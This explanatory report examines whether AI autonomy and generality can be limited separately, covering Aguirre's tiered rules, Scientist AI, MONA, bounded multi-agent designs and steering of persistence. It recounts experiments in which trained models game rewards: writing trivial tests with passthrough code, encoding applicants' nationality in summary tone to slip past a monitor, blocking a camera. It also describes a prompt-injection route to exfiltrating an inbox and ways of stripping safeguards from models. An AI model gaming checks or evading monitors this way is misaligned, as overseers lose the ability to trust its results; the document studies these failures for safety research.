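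Companies can also make an agent narrow without buying a separate product. OpenAI sells plugins, which combine instructions for a particular kind of work with connections to a company's data. A sales plugin can give the agent the team's playbook and customer records. Among OpenAI's heaviest business customers, 21% of weekly users used a plugin, compared with 9% at typical firms. If this becomes the usual way to specialise an agent, buyers will get one narrow workflow while paying for a product that could handle many others.

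Anthropic, which develops general models, had $16.3 billion in revenue in the first half of 2026, about 13.5 times its revenue in the same months of 2025 (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Its five largest customers brought in about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year. These customers may well be companies that build Claude into their own products, though a single employer with many thousands of programmers could also spend a great deal.

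Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, calculates that models no more than six months old account for over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. This suggests that customers quickly adopt more generally capable models, even if they use them for one task. But some may switch because the new model is the default or because Anthropic is withdrawing the old one, a risk Anthropic discloses in the S-1.

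The effect of a purchase also depends on how the developer spends the revenue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as a plan to have AI improve AI, which Anthropic says it must do to keep up with its rivals. If that reading is right, a hospital that pays for a tightly restricted agent would help fund, in a small way, models that are more general and can work alone for longer.

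How little a model's developer earns from a narrow agent depends on the agent. The teams Pan and colleagues studied described the cost of running their models as negligible compared with the cost of expert labour. If the insurer's claims agent made five requests to a model for each claim, at two cents a request, the model's developer would receive $10,000 for 100,000 claims a year. That is less than it might earn from a team of 20 office workers using a general assistant. Narrow agents could therefore handle a large share of the world's routine transactions and still provide only a modest share of the money for new models.

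There is good evidence that narrow products depend on general models. They plausibly also fund those models, but nobody has shown how much they contribute. OpenAI's token figures don't measure this contribution, because they compare Codex with ChatGPT and leave out the API, which is how another company's narrow product would normally reach the model.

### Figures that would separate the two readings

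Companies already have some of the missing figures in their accounts. A developer such as Anthropic could report how its API revenue splits between fixed workflows and open-ended agents, and sellers of specialised products could publish their renewal rates and what they pay for models.

| Figure | If firms want narrow autonomy | If narrow products are layers that support general models |
|---|---|---|
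| Specialised subscriptions after a firm buys a general agent | Mostly renewed | Renewed or replaced by plugins for the general agent |
| Models inside specialised products | Increasingly small models trained for one job | Mostly the newest general models |
| Share of a specialist's revenue spent on general models | Low or falling | High or rising |
| Share of cases finished without a person | Rises most in specialised products | Rises in general agents too |

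Renewals alone would not break the link between autonomy and generality. Firms might keep buying specialised agents for years while the sellers spend more and more on general models to run them. Only a move to small, purpose-built models would break the link. Sellers whose agents have to reply quickly might make that move, since a smaller model can be faster.

An official business survey could cover customers of many vendors, whereas each vendor sees only its own. Asking whether a firm "uses AI" would put the claims agent and the general assistant in the same category. The survey would need to ask how many separate AI products the firm pays for, how many kinds of task each one handles, and what share of cases each completes before anyone looks at the result. Surveying the same firms every year could show whether those that give a product more freedom also start using it for more kinds of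 work.

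## Designs that hold one dimension down

Competition and customer demand push capable models towards more autonomy, so a dimension will probably stay low only if someone deliberately limits it. Researchers have proposed designs that limit autonomy, goal-directedness, planning horizon or generality. If one of these designs works on a capable model, that is good evidence that the dimensions can move separately, though the separation may not last if people can easily remove the limit.

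### A law against combining all three

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre, a physics professor, argues that the gravest risks come from systems that combine high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks, roughly what other authors call capability). Aguirre would permit systems that lack at least one of the three, and calls them Tool AI. The term is broader than in Karnofsky's essay because it includes systems that act alone, as long as they are narrow or weak.

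In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre considers systems with only one of autonomy, generality and capability the least worrying. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and AlphaGo is capable. Systems with two of these properties are more useful but riskier. The essay's chapter *Engineering the future* adds that being a tool doesn't make a system safe, and contrasts a chainsaw with a pet tiger.

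The proposed rules get stricter as the number of strong properties rises.

| Tier | System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Weak in all three | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | Strong in one | No requirements | Possibly a safety case, depending on risk and use |
| 2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
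| 3 | Strong in all three | Approved safety and security plan | Guaranteed limit on the risk of major harm, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| 4 | Any system above a computing limit | Banned | Banned |

AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, is strong only in capability, and GPT-4 is strong only in generality, so they belong in tier 1. MuZero, which learned to play many games, is strong in both capability and generality, so it belongs in tier 2.

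Liability law would discourage companies from building systems that are highly capable, general and autonomous all at once. Developers of such systems would have to pay for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, and a victim could claim from any company involved. The ordinary rules would apply if a developer showed that its system was weak, narrow or passive.

Aguirre accepts the scheme's drawbacks, such as slower progress towards curing diseases. He argues that AI tools in the hands of human scientists would still deliver most of the benefits, and that humanity can build more powerful systems later if someone finds a safe way.

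Counting properties also misses some dangers. Aguirre suggests that an expert AI system for virology should probably be in a higher tier, even if it is narrow and passive, because a person could use its advice to cause great harm.

The computing limit, 10²⁷ operations for training, would also weaken over time. Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given level of image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If the computation needed for large language models fell at that rate, then after five years a developer could stay within the limit and still match a model that would take about 10²⁹ operations today, because 2.5⁵ is about 98.

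Aguirre concedes in a footnote that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to raise the others. In particular, it may be difficult to build an extremely general and capable system that nobody can easily make autonomous. As remedies, Aguirre suggests training systems with a limited ability to plan and building "oracles" that avoid questions about what to do. Other researchers have worked out versions of both ideas.

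### Understanding without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system called Scientist AI that would explain the world without trying to change it. It would have broad knowledge and high capability but very little goal-directedness or autonomy. Researchers could use it to speed up their work, including on AI safety.

According to *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the design has two parts, a world model and an inference machine. Together they would approximate the answer that probability theory gives when several explanations fit the evidence:

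P(answer given data) = Σ P(theory given data) × P(answer given theory)

Suppose an engineer asks the system whether a cracked bridge will fail within a year. The system estimates a 70% chance that the concrete has only shrunk, which would put the risk of failure at 1%, and a 30% chance that the steel is corroding, which would put the risk at 20%. The overall risk is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 20% = 6.7%. The system reports this figure and leaves the engineer to decide whether to close the bridge. A system with a stake in the decision might have a reason to distort the figure.

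Scientist AI could also act as a guardrail for agents that other companies build. For example, it could estimate the chance that an agent's next action would cause serious harm, and software could block the action if the estimate was above one in 10,000. The predictor would then influence events without having a goal of its own.

The design is expensive because it departs from how developers usually build leading models. In the long-term plan, they would train both parts from scratch instead of adapting an existing language model. Gwern's argument about tools implies that the system might also learn more slowly than an agent that chooses its own experiments, though people could run the experiments the system recommends.

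A user could also supply the missing goal. If someone asks which message is most likely to persuade a customer to buy, sends it, reports the reply and asks again, the user and the predictor together form a system that pursues sales. A program could replace the user. Making the predictor refuse questions about actions would help, but many scientific questions are also practical. For example, the answer to "Which compound is most likely to shrink this tumour?" is both a prediction and, in effect, a treatment recommendation.

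### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", limits how far ahead training rewards reach. It is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a system takes several steps that work only in combination to get a high reward for something its designers don't want.

Ordinary reinforcement learning judges the first action by the total reward that follows, while MONA uses only the reward for that action and an overseer's approval of it:

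ordinary: *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ

MONA: *r*₁ + *a*₁

Here *a*₁ is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer can be a person, another AI model or a fixed rule, but it must not wait to see the action's results.

Suppose a model writes tests for a program and then writes the program. It earns 0.9 for any correct tests, thorough or trivial. It then earns 0.6 for code that passes most of the thorough tests, or 1.0 for code that passes all the trivial ones. Ordinary training uses the total reward, which is 1.5 with thorough tests and 1.9 with trivial ones, so it favours trivial tests. MONA trains the test-writing step only on the 0.9 earned for the tests themselves, so the model gains nothing by making its next step easier.

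A system trained with MONA can still carry out long plans, such as paying a school's deposit in March for a trip in June, because it can earn approval for the payment if an overseer understands the reason for it. MONA mainly prevents the system from using results to discover long plans whose point the overseer would not have seen. It therefore limits the source of the system's long plans more than their length.

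Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried the method in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests and then code, as in the example. They trained it on 649 problems, kept 500 for evaluation and repeated the training ten times with each method. They told the model to be a "bad programmer" because it was already too good at such problems to improve much.

After about 500 training steps, the ordinary version was cheating openly. When asked to sort a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, then a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA version wrote a program that did sort the list. This version earned less reward in training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

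In the second setting, the model summarised a loan application and then used its summary to decide whether to accept the application. The summary was not supposed to reveal the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised any reference to it. Farquhar and colleagues created synthetic data in which nationality predicted the right decision every time, while income minus expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

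The MONA version scored about 0.4. The ordinary version scored higher, and the monitor's penalties for it were below 0.002 out of 1. It had learned to describe English applicants more doubtfully than Welsh applicants with identical finances, and to use the tone of its descriptions when it made the decision. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, the ordinary version's score fell sharply, while the MONA version's hardly changed.

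The third setting was a simple game on a four-by-four grid. The designers wanted the agent to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent could instead block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The agent gained 1 point for each box and lost 0.01 for each step, so a second box offset the penalty for 100 steps, twice the maximum length of a game.

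*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports the final rates from Google DeepMind's published data and a new experiment in which the overseer had to learn what to approve.

| Training | Blocked the camera and cheated | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with a perfect overseer | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer | 0% | 11.9% |

The agent in the last row was safe but nearly useless. It was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, so the low figure may be weak evidence about learned overseers. But real overseers will be imperfect, and it remains unclear how much their errors would reduce performance. Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to a perfect overseer's judgements and found that the agent still did well without cheating at some training horizons.

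MONA fails if the overseer's approval depends on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a fixed copy of the model made the decision using each summary, and the summary's approval was based on the outcome. The model soon learned to write summaries that led the copy to use nationality, and cheating returned. MONA also can't prevent a hack that takes only one step, such as code that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. A model trained with MONA might still learn to please its overseer, as o3 learned to please its grader, but it would have no reason to set this up several steps in advance.

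The drawback of MONA is that the system won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't recognise. Move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and an overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise against using MONA on today's systems, where the danger from incomprehensible strategies is still limited, and present it as preparation for much more capable ones.

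### Many narrow parts

Another approach is to build a broad system out of limited parts. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, separate services each perform a bounded task, and together their range can approach that of a general intelligence. Aguirre cites the model as a detailed version of an idea in *Keep the Future Human*, that a system could be general as a whole even though no single part comes close.

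*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, by Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, makes a similar proposal for systems of AI agents. Designers would restrict what each agent knows, which tools it can use, how much computation it gets and which other agents it can contact. Records of the messages between agents would let people trace a failure to the part responsible.

Splitting an office assistant's work among several agents can help protect the user's data. Hyland and colleagues warn against letting one agent read private data, read untrusted web pages and communicate freely with the outside world. If a web page contained a hidden instruction to send the user's inbox to a stranger, such an agent could obey it. If one agent reads the web, another reads the inbox and a third sends messages, the agent that sees the instruction can't read the inbox or send messages.

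The protection depends on the orchestrator, the agent that coordinates the others. If it reads everything and can direct every other agent, it can pass the hidden instruction and the inbox to the agent that sends messages. Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that a powerful orchestrator would bring back the single general agent they want to avoid. They suggest giving orchestrators narrow duties, having several check one another, and referring critical decisions to people.

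Dividing the work also has drawbacks. Hyland and colleagues expect less general capability for the same amount of computation, and coordination takes effort. Ten agents that can all communicate with one another form 45 pairs to monitor, and a hundred form 4,950. Designers can reduce the number of pairs by allowing fewer connections, but then information may not reach the agent that needs it.

Some work may not divide well. Open-ended research often requires someone to notice that a fact from one field solves a problem in another, and specialists who see only their own part may miss it. Hyland and colleagues would send such tasks to people or to more general agents. This is sensible, but the most valuable work might still go to the more general agents they want to use less.

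### Turning down persistence inside a model

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, by contrast, proposes changing the model's internal activity while it runs. The changes would target the paper's three dimensions of agency: preference rigidity, independent operation and goal persistence. Researchers would give models tasks that show more or less of each dimension, and look for a direction in the model's internal activity that tracks the difference. A program could then use that direction to measure the dimension and raise or lower it.

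Suppose a model has only two internal numbers, its state is (3, 1), and the direction for goal persistence is (0.8, 0.6). The persistence score is 3 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.6 = 3. To lower the score by 2, the program subtracts twice the direction from the state, which gives a new state of (1.4, −0.2) and a score of 1.4 × 0.8 − 0.2 × 0.6 = 1. Real models have thousands of such numbers at each layer.

Regulators could set different limits for different uses. An agent that runs critical infrastructure might have high persistence, for reliability, but little independence. A research assistant could have more independence as long as it remained easy to redirect. Insurers could charge more to cover agents with higher levels of these properties, and governments could ban agents that exceed a set level.

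Reading a model's internal activity could also reveal persistence that a deceptive model hid in its answers. But the activity being scored might only represent the concept of persistence, as it would in a story about a stubborn sailor, and have no effect on how long the model itself keeps trying. Soares argues that long tasks require a system to keep returning to its target, so persistence may also be hard to lower without making the model less useful. The limit would then have to fall in a narrow range, low enough for the agent to accept a correction but high enough for it to recover from a missing file.

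### From chat model to agent

Persistence can also come from outside the model. If a model tends to give up after two failures, a simple program can restate the goal and prompt it to try again. Several other dimensions can come from outside the model too, as the example of a school secretary planning a museum trip for 60 pupils shows.

At first, the secretary uses a capable chat model with no tools. It writes a good itinerary and stops. The school's programmer then adds one component at a time.

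| Addition | What the system can now do | What rises most |
|---|---|---|
| A loop that asks for the next step after each answer | Work through transport, tickets and lunch without new messages | Autonomy |
| A file of notes that the model rereads at every step | Return to the same trip after an error or a weekend | Goal-directedness |
| A list of jobs with deadlines | Book the coach before the cheap seats go, and balance cost against travel time | Planning horizon and goal complexity |
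| Web search and the school calendar | Use real prices and avoid exam days | Capability |
| An email account and a payment card | Make the bookings | Efficacy |
| A timer that starts the system every term | Propose and arrange the next trip without a request | Autonomy |

The additions depend on one another. The list of deadlines would be little use without notes, and the payment card would be useless without a loop or a person to act on the model's answers. A weak model in the same scaffold might book the wrong museum or repeat the same search over and over. Still, every dimension in the table rises without the programmer retraining the model.

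The model's generality does not appear in the table because it was already high. This shows that autonomy can be easier to add than generality, a difference that Aguirre's tiers leave out. A capable general adviser and an expert driverless car fall in the same tier because each is strong in two of the three properties. A loop and a few tools can give the adviser the autonomy it lacks, but they would not make the car's driving software general.

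Narrow services can still become a broad system if someone joins them. A translation service, a route planner and a payment service could arrange the museum trip if something decided which service to use and what request to send it. A fixed menu would handle only the cases its programmers expected. A general language model could handle far more and is the easiest option to add. Much of the system's generality would then come from the model.

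In early 2025, Aguirre expected additions like these to matter more than larger models. Aguirre forecast a 90% chance that human-level agency (the ability to act in pursuit of goals) would come from combining current models with other known techniques, a 5% chance that it would come from scaling up current methods, and a 5% chance that it would come from new methods. For long-term planning, the figures were 85%, 10% and 5%.

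### Where the limit has to be

A company can limit the model, the product that contains it, or the larger system around the product. Limits on a product are the easiest to impose and to remove. A chat window that stops after each answer keeps the model's autonomy low only for people who use that window. A business that buys access through an API can write its own loop to keep the model running, and anyone who can download the model can do the same without the developer's knowledge.

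Under Aguirre's rules, a system counts as strongly autonomous if people can easily make it perform long tasks without much supervision, and as passive only if it would remain very limited after modest changes. Aguirre lists GPT-4 as lacking strong autonomy, and says that general models mostly worked as assistants because they were not competent enough for complex actions. As models improve, however, the same loop produces a more effective agent. This makes the test much stricter than it first appears, since a chat product could lose its passive status when its model becomes more capable, even if its designers added no way for it to act.

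By this test, the leading general models of late 2026 would not be passive, because companies already run them as agents. A system that was general, capable and passive would need either a limit inside the model that still held when someone ran it in a loop, or a developer that kept the model on its own computers and controlled every way of using it. The second option controls access to the model more than it makes the model itself safe, and it fails if someone steals the model.

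Limits inside the model hold better but are not permanent. Training with MONA changes the model itself, so adding tools would not remove its effects, but someone with a copy of the model could train it further with ordinary rewards. The persistence control is easier to defeat because it is applied while the model runs, so anyone with the model's parameters could leave it out. Aguirre advises regulators to assume that people will remove any safeguard they can from a widely available model.

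A limit on a system made of many parts would have to apply to the whole system. A regulator that checked only the parts could certify a translation service, a route planner and a payment service as narrow and never examine the program that connects them. One limit on the whole would be a rule that a person must approve any payment the combined system proposes.

Defenders of these designs can answer that a limit can be useful even if it can be removed. Most companies want to obey the law and keep their insurance, and liability for everyone involved would discourage the programmer who adds the loop as well as the developer who sells the model. Hyland and colleagues argue that their design shifts the risks towards problems that people have long managed, such as fraud and collusion in markets. They also point out that separating knowledge from authority, and planning from execution, adds a check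 before a dangerous idea can be carried out.

Aguirre also replies that developers should have to give numbers, such as the probability that a system will exceed its permitted actions, and justify them. They might prove some properties mathematically, such as that a program has a working off switch. Programmers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and Aguirre hopes that AI will extend such proofs to the scaffolds around models and eventually to the models themselves. A proof about a scaffold would help only while people used that scaffold.

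These replies work better against accidents and commercial temptation than against someone determined to build a dangerous agent, who needs only one capable general model without an effective limit.

### What researchers have tried on capable models

MONA has the strongest experimental support of these designs, but the most capable model in its experiments, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026 and took only two steps in each task. The grid game lasted longer but used simple agents that could do nothing else. The experiments show that shortening the reach of rewards can prevent some kinds of cheating, but they didn't test whether a model trained this way could do a week's work.

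The other designs have less evidence to support them. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* still described training a Scientist AI from scratch as a long-term plan in October 2025. Hyland and colleagues support their design mainly with theory, results from existing multi-agent software, and comparisons with firms, markets and living organisms, rather than a trial of it. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* proposes its controls as a hypothesis. The idea is plausible because researchers have used related methods to make language models more truthful and less inclined to flatter, but honesty in one answer is easier to adjust than persistence over hundreds of steps.

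Aguirre's scheme is a proposal for laws, so a laboratory cannot test it as a whole. But researchers could test how easily engineers can undo the limits on which its passive category depends. They could take a leading model with one of these limits built in, give skilled engineers a month to add loops, memory, tools and further training, and measure how much autonomy or persistence the engineers restored and at what cost.
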